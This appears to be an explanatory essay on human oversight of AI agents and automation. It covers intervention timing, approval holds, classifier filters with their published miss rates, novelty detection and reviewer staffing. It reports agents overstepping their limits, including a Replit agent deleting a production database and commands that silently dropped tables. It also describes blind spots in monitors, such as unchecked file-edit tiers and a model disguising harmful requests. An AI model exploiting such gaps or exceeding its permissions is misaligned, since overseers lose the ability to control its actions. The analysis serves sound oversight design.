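Many organisations save people's attention by having them step in only when something goes wrong, an approach called *management by exception*. Dekker and Woods (1999) tested it for air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. Under proposals of the time, pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would intervene only in exceptional situations.

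Dekker and Woods asked four working air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to handle an imagined incident under the proposed rules. In the incident, an aircraft near two crossing streams of traffic loses its radio and stops reporting its altitude just after announcing a climb. Nobody knows how high it is or where it will go.

One controller suggested taking control of all incoming aircraft at once, but the others objected that this would cause a "mad scramble" and waste airspace. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have flooded the controllers with messages. Taking over only the nearest aircraft would have left controlled and uncontrolled planes in the same airspace, which might have made things worse. A general warning would have helped little, because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do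 anything.

Dekker and Woods describe this as a double bind. A controller who intervenes early does not know which aircraft are in danger, so must intervene broadly and struggles to justify it because nothing has happened yet. A controller who waits gets the evidence but uses up the time to act on it. The participants had no hard time limit, which makes their failure to agree more striking, but it also means the study did not measure how long such decisions take.

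The dilemma arises partly from what counts as an exception. Dekker and Woods distinguish an *anomaly*, where the process behaves unexpectedly, from an *exception*, where the people or machines in charge are not handling it well. A pedestrian in the road is an anomaly, which becomes an exception if the car will not brake for her, and that is obvious only when little time is left. Similarly, an overseer who watches an AI agent list a company's largest databases cannot tell whether it is writing a report or choosing a database to delete. Stopping the agent then would interrupt many harmless reports, but after the delete command it may be too late.

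Experience may not teach overseers when to intervene. After a close call they tend to intervene earlier, but doing so prevents them from learning whether the trouble would have resolved itself, so they may drift back to waiting longer until the next close call. Dekker and Woods conclude that no amount of training can remove this dilemma. Their conclusion follows wherever evidence of danger arrives about as late as the last chance to act, but one small exploratory study and its companions cannot establish it for every job.

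Automatic alarms don't remove the dilemma either, because someone has to choose the threshold that triggers them. A low threshold sets off alarms before they mean much, while with a high one the situation is already deteriorating when the overseer is alerted. Dekker and Woods would rather have the machine continuously report how much effort it needs to keep things under control, so that the overseer can start investigating before a crisis. This gives the overseer an earlier sign of trouble, but it requires a machine that can detect its own difficulties, and Uber's software reported no faults on the night of the crash.

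### Five ways to gain time

The other remedies lengthen the time before harm becomes irreversible. They differ most in what happens when the overseer does nothing.

| Measure | If the overseer does nothing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the system | It continues, more slowly | All work takes longer, including the safe part |
| Hold each action until someone approves it | The action does not happen | The agent waits, and requests pile up |
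| Delay irreversible steps | The action goes ahead when the delay ends | Useful steps wait too, and someone still has to look |
| Make actions reversible by default | The action happens, and someone can undo it for a while | Storage, and extra work to keep copies usable |
| Stop automatically when nobody answers | The system halts | Interrupted work, and danger where halting is unsafe |

Slowing a system down helps most when its own speed creates the danger. If the car in the earlier example travelled at 25 miles per hour, its driver would have about 9 seconds instead of 4.5 to respond to an obstacle that became visible at the same distance. But slowing an agent, unlike slowing an Atari game, doesn't slow the world around it.

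The distinction between a hold and a delay comes from the engineer Sheridan's list of levels of automation, which Dekker and Woods reproduce. At one level, a hold, the machine acts only if the overseer approves. At the next, a delay, the overseer has a limited time to veto the action before the machine takes it. A delay lets work continue when the overseer is busy, but it also lets a harmful action through when the overseer is asleep. In the database case, a 24-hour delay before deletion would give the company a day to discover that "test" contained customer records, provided someone received and read a notice. The disk would also stay full for another day.

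Making actions reversible by default gives people time to intervene even if nobody is watching when the agent acts. If the delete command only hides the database for 30 days, the engineers will learn of the mistake as soon as customers can't place orders, and they can restore the database. The hidden database still takes up storage for those 30 days, which is awkward when the task was to free up space. The agent must also lack permission to delete it permanently. Reversible defaults can't undo a leak of customer addresses once outsiders have copied them.

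An automatic stop works only if someone has planned a safe way to stop. When Uber's cars were about to leave the mapped test area, they warned the operator, and if the operator did not take over, they sounded another alert and gradually slowed down. Slowing down is reasonable on an empty street but may cause a crash on a motorway. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and halting an insulin pump may harm the patient. An agent that stops after moving half of a company's records to a new system can also leave the software in a dangerous state, so it may have to finish or undo the step before it halts.

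Holding every action until an overseer approves it removes the formal deadline for intervening but creates a queue. The agent that issues four commands a second produces 14,400 an hour, which would take one person 20 hours to review at five seconds each. If the agent waits for approval every time, it slows to a twentieth of its normal speed, and the overseer has no time for anything else. Even without a formal deadline, the overseer will face pressure to hurry from people waiting for the agent's work.

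### Does machine speed rule out human blocking?

Some writers conclude from this that human approval is unworkable. In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) argues that organisations use machine learning largely because it is fast and cheap, so slowing it to human speed removes much of its benefit. He adds that people cannot truly control it at full speed. He quotes Richard Danzig, who compared human decision-makers in such systems to people riding powerful animals they can hardly assess across ground they cannot see.

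The argument has become more pressing in war, where AI has cut the time from finding a target to striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times. The column also mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a partly automated car drive straight into an object, which suggests that people may not intervene even when they have time.

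The usual reply is that only consequential actions need a hold, because most of what a fast system does is harmless. Suppose one in 2,000 of the agent's commands could cause serious damage. The overseer would receive about seven of these an hour and could spend five minutes on each, leaving almost 25 minutes of the hour free. The agent would run at full speed between holds and could often work on something else while it waited. Amazon reportedly follows a similar approach with code, requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by more junior colleagues. AI may help those colleagues write changes much faster, but the company doesn't have to release each change within seconds.

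Manheim himself proposes something similar, in which software would run within limits that people set and revise at their own pace, and would stop for review when it detected unusual behaviour. His example is a system that bans propaganda accounts. It would pause for human review if the accounts' behaviour suddenly changed, because an opponent might be trying to trick it into banning innocent people. He knew of no such system in 2018, and he presents the idea as a stopgap that does not guarantee safety.

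The reply depends on software picking out the consequential actions, which is hard when the harm is unfamiliar. The software would probably have let the change to the backup company's settings file through without a hold. The reply also assumes that consequential actions can wait. Deleting a database can wait until morning, as can most purchases and software releases, so the machine's speed is no reason to give up human approval for these actions.

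When a self-driving car must brake for a pedestrian, there is no time for a human to intervene. In such cases, people have to limit what the machine may do beforehand. Manheim describes a rule that requires each self-driving car to stay far enough behind the car ahead to stop even if that car brakes as hard as physically possible. If every car obeys the full set of such rules, a mathematical proof shows that they will not collide with each other. Stock exchanges use a cruder limit, a "circuit breaker" that restricts how far prices can move. It works without a model of why prices are falling, but it offers much weaker protection, and traders' algorithms can still do damage within the limit.

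## How do oversight needs differ between routine and non-routine tasks?

A *routine task* is one whose possible harms people have seen before and can describe, so an organisation can write rules against them in advance. A stock exchange, for example, can limit price movements because it knows which harm it wants to prevent. A *non-routine task* can produce harms that nobody has seen or listed. Nobody can write a rule against such a harm beforehand, so someone has to recognise it the first time it appears rather than check actions against a list.

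### Skill, rules and knowledge

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen studied people who ran and repaired technical systems, and in 1983 he divided their work into three levels:

- In *skill-based* work, people act smoothly with little conscious thought, as an experienced driver does when keeping a car in its lane.
- In *rule-based* work, they recognise a familiar kind of situation and apply a rule they have learned for it.
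- In *knowledge-based* work, no rule fits, so they have to reason from their understanding of how the system works and predict what each option would do.

Overseers work at all three levels, using skill, rules, or knowledge. The people who watched Pong probably needed little more than skill after the first few minutes. An overseer who refuses every command that deletes files outside the project folder follows a rule. Judging a plan for a new payment system takes knowledge and is slow. That slowness may help explain why Johnsen and Park allow ten minutes for a control-room crisis, while the average driver takes over in under three seconds.

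The level depends on the person as well as the action. A database administrator may have a rule for a command that a new employee would have to reason through. Overseers can also work at the wrong level without noticing. In the backup case, the overseer correctly applied a sensible rule about temporary files to a change that required knowledge-based work.

### Refunds and a payment system

Suppose an online shop has one agent that issues refunds and another that redesigns its payment system.

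The shop has issued refunds for years and knows how they go wrong. The customer may never have paid, may already have been refunded, may ask for more than the purchase price, or may want the money sent to a different card. An overseer can check a refund for these four problems in a minute or two. A wrong refund of $30 does little damage, so the overseer can check just a sample of the agent's 500 daily refunds.

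Suppose the overseer checks ten refunds a day and recognises every error among them. If the agent gets one refund in 20 wrong, the overseer has a 97 per cent chance of finding an error within a week. If the agent gets one in 1,000 wrong, the overseer will take about 100 days on average to find the first error. By then the agent will have issued about 50 wrong refunds, worth $1,500 in total, which most shops could tolerate.

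The second agent proposes that the shop record a sale when the bank confirms the payment, instead of when the customer places the order. The warehouse software and the quarterly tax report both use that record, and the agent may not know about either. A checklist covers only dangers the shop has met before, so the overseer has to find out which programs read the record, what each does if the bank takes a day to confirm, and how the shop could return to the old system. Judging the answers requires someone who understands both payments and this shop.

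If the redesign consists of 40 changes and one of them would stop orders from reaching the warehouse, an overseer who reads a sample of four has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. To protect the shop, the overseer has to read all 40 with full attention.

Most jobs mix routine and non-routine work. The redesign agent also lists files and runs tests hundreds of times, and the refund agent occasionally gets a request unlike any it has handled before. Organisations therefore tend to sort individual actions, rather than whole jobs, by risk.

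### Bainbridge's irony

Organisations usually automate the work they can describe and leave the rest to people. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial process control, explained why this makes the remaining work harder. A designer who tries to eliminate operators still leaves them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate" (quoted in *Isn't it ironic, don't you think*, a 2018 Inner Airmanship article on piloting). These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them.

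The operator also loses practice. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years only monitoring may now be inexperienced again. But people usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions, so they need more skill than before.

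The same thing could happen to the person who oversees refunds. A clerk who handles all 500 requests a day learns what an ordinary refund looks like, so odd ones stand out. Once software clears 490 of them, the clerk sees only the ten odd ones. A clerk who did the job before the software arrived can draw on years of practice, but a successor may never have handled an ordinary refund.

Bainbridge's evidence concerned the control of physical processes, and the ability to judge an agent's proposals may not fade in the same way. However, in Spatola's experiments, people who had relied on direct answers from an AI system became worse at noticing its errors. To keep its clerk in practice, a shop could have the clerk process 20 ordinary refunds a week by hand, which would take less than an hour. Keeping people in practice for non-routine work is harder, because they can't rehearse for harms that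 nobody has anticipated. They can still work through past incidents, which at least exercises the same kind of reasoning.

### Software first, people second

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the usual division of labour for Codex, the company's coding agent, which should carry out low-risk everyday actions without interruption and stop for review before higher-risk ones. A filter identifies the risky actions and escalates them to a person.

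If the filter misses a share *f* of the harmful actions, and the person misses a share *h* of the harmful ones they receive, the share that gets through is:

*f* + (1 − *f*) × *h*

Suppose the filter misses 5 per cent of harmful actions and the person mistakenly approves 10 per cent of those it escalates. Of 1,000 harmful actions, 50 never reach the person, who approves 95 of the remaining 950. In total 145 get through, or 14.5 per cent. Even a person who made no mistakes would leave the miss rate at 5 per cent, because they would never see the 50 actions the filter missed.

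On these figures, the person would do better alone, missing only 10 per cent. The case for the filter is that nobody would keep their miss rate down to 10 per cent while reviewing everything. Of the 10,000 monthly commands, 5 are harmful. If the filter also flags 2 per cent of the safe ones, the overseer would receive about 205 commands, and about one in 43 would be harmful instead of one in 2,000. Both changes should help the overseer pay attention, but in Yan's experiment, people who reviewed only the actions that software passed to them approved slightly more of the oversteps than people who reviewed everything.

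A filter that blocked everything it flagged would miss only 5 per cent of harmful actions. Adding a person who can release flagged actions raises the miss rate, so the reason to add one is to undo false alarms. The same is true when the second reviewer is software. The error rates Anthropic gives for its two-stage classifier imply that the second stage released about 95 per cent of the safe actions the first had flagged, and about 11 per cent of the harmful ones. If the agent can easily find another way to do its task, a false alarm does little harm, and blocking the action outright is safer than asking someone.

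*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a large system of this kind. At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose by 51 per cent in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share that people reviewed within 24 hours fell. Part of Meta's filter is a model that scores each change for its risk of causing an incident. Flagging the riskiest 10 per cent of changes catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. A company that relied on this score alone and had people review only the flagged changes would miss at least 40 per cent of the harmful ones, however good its reviewers were.

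At Meta, a language model also reads most of the changes and must place every part in a category that Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code or adding tests. If it finds a sign of risk, such as a logic error or a security flaw, the change goes to a person. The system reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes.

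That ratio is weak evidence of how well the filter can replace human review, because the system selects changes that look safe, and these would probably have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues say that it is not a causal estimate. The ratio does suggest that Meta can recognise a large class of routine changes.

### Recognising what is new

A filter learns from harms that people have already seen. To protect against new kinds of harm, an organisation needs a *novelty detector*, software that flags situations unlike any before and escalates them to a person. If the detector misses a new danger, the only remaining check may be a filter that was not trained on anything like it.

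Suppose an agent encounters 20 new kinds of catastrophic action over several years, and the human reviewer judges every escalated one correctly. The detector must then miss no more than about 1 in 2,000 to keep the chance of any getting through below 1 per cent. A shop's ordinary filter for wrong refunds can have a far higher miss rate, because the shop can absorb the losses and write a new rule after each kind of error.

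Testing whether a detector misses fewer than 1 in 2,000 new dangers is close to impossible. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would require the detector to catch about 6,000 in a row, and an organisation that had 6,000 examples to test with would already know about those dangers. If the detector were set to flag anything even slightly unfamiliar, the overseer would soon be approving every command again, because nearly every command differs from earlier ones in some detail, such as a file name.

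Only some new dangers look different from past situations. A novelty detector might have alerted a person when the bird in Road Runner went to a corner of the screen that was missing from the Blocker's training data. But a detector that compared only commands would not have flagged the change that ruined the backup.

Meta's list of safe categories offers partial protection. When software may approve only changes that fit a known safe category, an unfamiliar change goes to a person even if nothing marks it as dangerous. But the software can still put an unfamiliar change in a familiar category, as the overseer did in the backup case.

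### A theorem about asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, ICML 2025) works out when an agent can learn safely by asking about unfamiliar situations. In the paper's model, the agent faces *T* situations in sequence, and in each one it either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and multiplying these probabilities gives the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all *T* situations. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

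The agent should eventually do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. Plaut and colleagues circulated a first version in 2024, which measures the shortfall, or *regret*, as:

(mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout) − (agent's chance)

The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to other situations. The paper assumes *local generalisation*, meaning that an answer for one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If each situation is a list of *n* numbers, using an answer from one situation in another reduces safety by at most a constant *L* times the distance between their lists.

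This assumption is not enough on its own. In the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action that the agent cannot infer from the other sections. A wrong action reduces safety only slightly, but the agent has to guess in every section where it has not asked.

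For example, with a million situations, 10,000 sections, two possible actions and *L* = 1, a wrong action has an average probability of only 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe. But an agent that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong in about 450,000 situations. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The result becomes positive when the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn if its mistakes were harmless. More exactly, the mentor must be following one of a known set of policies, and this set must not be too complicated by one of two standard measures. (Under the weaker measure, the situations must also be partly random, so that an adversary cannot choose them exactly.) The agent then proceeds as follows:

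1. It gives each candidate policy a weight and picks one at random, favouring those with more weight.
2. In a few randomly chosen situations, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of the policies that would have answered differently.
3. In the other situations, it looks for the most similar earlier case in which the mentor took the action it now intends to take. If even that case is too different, it asks.
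4. Otherwise it acts.

The first two steps limit how often the agent makes a mistake. The third limits how dangerous each mistake can be, because the agent acts alone only when the mentor has taken the same action in a similar case. As *T* grows, both the regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks the mentor fall towards zero.

The rate of questions may fall very slowly. In the 2024 version, the limit on the number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of situations the agent faces and *n* is how many numbers describe each one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent that faces a million situations might ask about 100,000 questions if *n* is 1, and about 720,000 if *n* is 10. These are upper limits, so the agent may need fewer questions in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee the overseer a light workload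 over any realistic period.

The result's safety guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a company's agent that learned from Anthropic's paid testers could learn to approve dangerous commands. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use a system if no such mentor exists. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can wait for an answer.

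The similarity assumption is the hardest to meet. Two databases whose names begin with "test" look alike, but deleting one may be harmless while deleting the other could ruin the company. Local generalisation holds only if the distance measure puts them far apart, for instance by accounting for recent customer orders. The algorithm can use this measure without access to its internals, but something has to compute it. In effect, the theorem shows what an agent could achieve with a good novelty detector, but not how to build one.

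### Judging a random sample

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a suggestion by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Before each action, the system predicts what a person would say about it, and has a tiny chance, say 0.001 per cent, of actually consulting them. It acts on its prediction either way, and the real answers are used to check and improve the predictions.

The overseer can take hours over each decision, even if the system had to act within a second. An agent that issued four commands a second all day would consult them three or four times, so they could study each case or discuss it with others. They could also notice objections that nobody had thought to write down as rules. If the system predicted this careful judgement well enough, it might do better than a person who had five seconds to review each command.

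Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested how well software predicts simpler judgements. They asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant could share in various situations, and trained a model to predict their choices. The model was right 85.1 per cent of the time overall and 94.4 per cent of the time on its most confident predictions, so about one in 18 of those was still wrong. The participants also often gave the assistant too much or too little access, and a model that predicted their decisions perfectly would repeat those mistakes.

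Random sampling does not stop a catastrophe outside the sample. If the system wrongly predicts that the overseer would let it delete the "test" database, it deletes the database, with only a 1 in 100,000 chance of consulting anyone. Even if it does consult the overseer, the answer may arrive after the deletion, because the system acts on its prediction either way. At 10,000 commands a month, 5 of them harmful, the overseer would see a harmful command about once in 1,700 years. Christiano accepts that a system that understands people poorly will make errors a human overseer would have caught.

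A larger sample works well for refunds, where the shop wants to know the average error rate and can tolerate the errors it finds. An organisation can also check a filter by reviewing a random sample of the actions the filter cleared. It can then estimate how many harmful actions got through without human review, provided they are common enough to appear in the sample.

### What coding agents do now

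Of the 21 agent products in the April 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, 16 let people limit what the agent can reach (such as certain folders or websites), 15 ask for approval during the work, and 14 let people write rules for the agent. Limits on access tend to widen over time, because users click "always allow" and rarely take a permission back. Only two products let people narrow an agent's permissions again. In 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to limits that were too broad for the task.

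They also write that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. This was already doubtful when the survey appeared. Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review (released in April 2026) both let a model approve actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, although people still set the outer limits.

Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers. Actions that only read or search go ahead. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because people can usually undo them. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions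 on every plan by November 2026.

OpenAI separates routine from non-routine actions by whether they stay inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area in which the agent can do little damage. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. The agent carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox without review. A second model reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The user therefore made three decisions instead of 720, which would leave very little routine work to practise on.

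Both companies have published how often these checks miss harmful actions:

| Automated check | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 trials with dangerous commands, also shown to paid testers | 11% |
| Anthropic | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements to the classifier | 7% |
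| OpenAI | Artificial cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% |
| OpenAI | Artificial cases in which hidden instructions misled the agent | 0.7% |

Most of these tests used artificial cases, and the companies ran or commissioned them. The only test with real actions had the highest miss rate. In Anthropic's work with the safety organisation Apollo Research, the miss rate was 12 per cent before Anthropic improved the classifier. Apollo then tried a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, and the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed. This is encouraging for attacks that resemble known ones, but it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new kind of harm.

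Both companies acknowledge the limits. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not check what happens inside the sandbox, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Actions that only look routine

Sorting by risk fails when a harmful action looks like a routine one. Short, ordinary requests can lead to such actions. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated copies of code. The agent issued a command to delete copies on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent tried to cancel the job with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to someone else.

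A risky action can also fall into a tier that nobody checks. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in managing software systems, in which 81 per cent of the harmful actions got through. Many were edits to project files, which the classifier does not check. Such edits are usually easy to undo, but if another program uses the file to configure live servers, the damage may spread before anyone reverses it. The ambiguous tasks make the 81 per cent figure a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show where the sorting of actions into tiers is weakest.

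In other cases the command does more than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that Claude Code's auto mode allowed. Both were exactly what the user had requested. One ran a deployment tool that also replaced a source file with a comment. The other updated a database but also deleted three of its tables. The paper proposes running each command in a sandbox first and showing the reviewer what changed. For the database command, the sandbox report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for an automated reviewer to block it. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

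This bases the decision to call a command routine on what it does, which is better than going by what it looks like. The reports are short enough that a person could read them too, with a median of 0.9 kilobytes compared with 62.5 for the full record. But a trial run can miss harm that comes later, as in the backup case.

Finally, a routine task can stop being routine because something around it changes. Suppose the online shop moves to a payment company that refunds cancelled orders automatically. The refund agent keeps issuing refunds too, so customers who cancel get their money back twice. Each of the agent's refunds passes the four-point check because the shop's records don't show the payment company's refund. An overseer who checks a sample against those records will also approve the refunds, but will probably find the error within days if they compare even a few with the bank statement.

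Meta requires each type of AI-generated maintenance task to have a clean record over 60 days before its changes can skip human review. That record shows the task was safe under the old conditions, so an organisation should also have a person review the first actions after any change in a connected system. Meta also limits how many changes each type of task can make per day, from 10 to 2,000, and this safeguard works even if nobody notices that a connected system has changed (Adams et al.). If the shop capped refunds at 500 a day, at $30 each, it would lose less than $15,000 a day to double payments.

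## When does oversight need a large team, and how large?

One clerk can oversee a shop's refund agent by checking a sample. An organisation may need more people than that for several reasons:

- Its agents propose more actions than one person can review.
- Its agents work around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so if staff work 35 hours each, the organisation needs 4.8 people to keep one seat filled, even if only one request arrives each night.
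- Some requests cannot wait their turn when several arrive together.
- No single person understands everything the agents do. Keeping one specialist in each of five fields on duty at all times takes 24 people.

Volume matters in training as well as in daily use, because someone has to produce the examples from which a Blocker learns.

### The human cost of training a Blocker

Saunders and colleagues worked out how long a person must watch an agent before a Blocker can take over. If the person spends *t* seconds on each observation (one frame of the game and the agent's proposed action), the total time *C* is *t* multiplied by the number of observations. Most observations are safe, but the Blocker needs some number *N* of catastrophic ones to learn from. If one observation in ρ (the Greek letter rho) is catastrophic, the person has to watch ρ × *N* observations to collect them. Therefore:

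*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker learned from 120 attempted catastrophes. The overseer therefore spent 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The agent tried to enter the forbidden zone that often only because it was new to the game. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay out, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseers had started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. One person working 35 hours a week would need about a year and a half. (A draft in Evans's slides puts the trained agent's rate at one in 10,000 in one place, which would give 11 days.)

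Nineteen people could do this work in four weeks if the researchers ran 19 copies of the agent and gave each person one to watch. The total working hours would stay the same. Evans lists running copies in parallel as one possibility for live oversight.

Training the Blocker therefore takes more human labour when the agent is safer. The number of examples the Blocker needs depends on how hard the danger is to recognise, not on how careful the agent is. A more careful agent produces those examples less often, so the person has to review more actions to collect them.

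Real cars have the same problem. According to figures in Evans's slides, people intervened in Google's self-driving cars once every 1,244 miles in 2015 and once every 5,128 miles in 2016. To collect 120 interventions, Google would have had to drive about 149,000 miles at the first rate and 615,000 at the second. At the cars' average speed of about 30 miles per hour, those distances would take roughly 5,000 and 20,500 hours of a driver's attention. Many interventions were probably precautions, so collecting the same number of examples of real danger would have taken even longer.

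The formula also shows why the 2017 scheme would not extend to most other games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that watching them would take a person at least a year. Evans's slides give a figure of three years. The difference depends on the assumed time per frame. At Pong's 0.8 seconds, 100 million frames would take about two and a half years of continuous watching.

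### Ways to reduce the cost

People can't reduce *t* by much. Saunders and colleagues set its lower limit at a tenth of a second, and at that speed people would still have to watch the careful Pong agent continuously for two weeks. They suggest several ways to reduce the other two factors.

A Blocker that learns from fewer examples reduces *N*. Asking the overseer to explain what made an action catastrophic might also reduce it. If each explanation took one minute and the explanations cut the number of examples needed from 120 to 60, the overseer would spend an extra hour explaining and save 55 days of watching the careful agent.

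To reduce ρ, researchers can use an agent that explores aggressively and runs into many dangers early, or one that has learned in a simulator to seek out dangers. Using either agent is safe only while someone reliably blocks the dangerous actions it attempts.

Calling the person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar situation would also help, but it requires a reliable novelty detector. Saunders and colleagues point out that in some environments the person need not be on standby. The software can block the suspicious action and send it to someone to judge later. The organisation then needs enough people for the average workload rather than constant cover.

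### Staffing a fleet of 1,000 agents

The calculation is similar once agents are in daily use. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents day and night, each agent proposes 20 consequential actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each action.

1. The agents propose 20,000 actions an hour, which take 600,000 seconds to review. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so about 167 reviewers are busy at any moment.
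2. Nobody can review without pause. If reviewers are busy 70 per cent of the time (their *utilisation*), the company needs about 238 seats.
3. Filling each seat around the clock takes 4.8 people at 35 hours a week, so the company needs about 1,140 staff, before holidays and sick leave.

The company would employ more reviewers than it has agents. If software passes only 2 per cent of actions to people, the same calculation gives 3.3 busy reviewers, 4.8 seats and about 23 staff, but any harmful actions among the other 98 per cent would get through.

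Even with the filter, each of the 23 people would decide about 2,900 cases a week, or nearly 600 a working day. In Anthropic's test, the rate at which paid testers refused dangerous commands had fallen to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. If the company limited each reviewer to 50 decisions a day to keep them alert, it would need about 270 people. Nobody has established that 50 is the right limit, but the limit affects team size far more than refining the other figures would.

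The 30 seconds allowed for checking matter just as much. That may be enough time to check a command that deletes a folder, but the change that ruined the backup needed an hour.

### Why small teams need more slack

If requests arrived at perfectly even intervals, reviewers could be busy almost all the time and nobody would wait. In practice requests bunch together. *Queueing theory*, which began with the engineer Erlang's work on telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century, predicts how long they wait. In the simplest model, requests arrive independently at random and review times vary widely around an average *s*. With one reviewer who is busy a share *u* of the time, the average wait before a review begins is:

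*s* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

The wait grows slowly at first and then very fast as *u* approaches 1. Several reviewers who share one queue do much better, because a request waits only if all of them are busy at once. For reviews that average 30 seconds, the waits are:

| Utilisation | Average wait with one reviewer | Average wait with ten reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 seconds | 2 seconds |
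| 90% | 4.5 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 50 seconds |

This is also why oversight that requires specialists needs more people. If the ten reviewers specialize in ten different fields, each with a separate queue, each request waits as long as it would with one reviewer. To shorten the wait, a company can train each reviewer in two or three fields, or have generalists handle most cases and call a specialist for the rest.

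Small teams need proportionally more slack because their workload varies more relative to its average. If a company needs *a* reviewers on average, the number it needs at a given moment typically varies by about the square root of *a*. This is about 13 reviewers, or 8 per cent, for the average of 167 busy reviewers, and about 1.8, or 55 per cent, for the average of 3.3.

Urgency increases the number of reviewers needed, especially in a small pool. If a person has to start on 99 per cent of requests within five seconds, the large pool needs about 183 seats, only a tenth more than the average number busy. The small pool needs nine seats, almost three times the average number busy, so its reviewers would be idle more than 60 per cent of the time. Staffing nine seats around the clock takes 43 people instead of 23. With only five seats, about a quarter of requests would wait longer than five seconds.

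The company needs much less spare reviewing capacity for requests that can wait until the next day. If reviewers worked through these requests during office hours and were busy 90 per cent of the time, 18 people could handle the escalated 2 per cent. However, they would have even less rest between decisions, so they might be less attentive.

### When every agent asks at once

These calculations assume that requests arrive independently. But agents of the same design often encounter the same problem at the same time, and a shared queue offers little protection when their requests arrive together.

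Suppose a faulty update makes the filter escalate 6 per cent of actions, instead of 2 per cent, for an hour. The company's five seats can handle 600 requests an hour, but 1,200 arrive. By the end of the hour 600 are waiting, and the newest will wait an hour. When escalations return to 400 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 200 an hour, so it takes another three hours to clear.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed some responses, and the delays added to the congestion.

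San Francisco officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). Some of the stalled cars blocked emergency crews and public transport. The stoppages may have had several causes, so the figure does not measure how often a car was waiting for a person.

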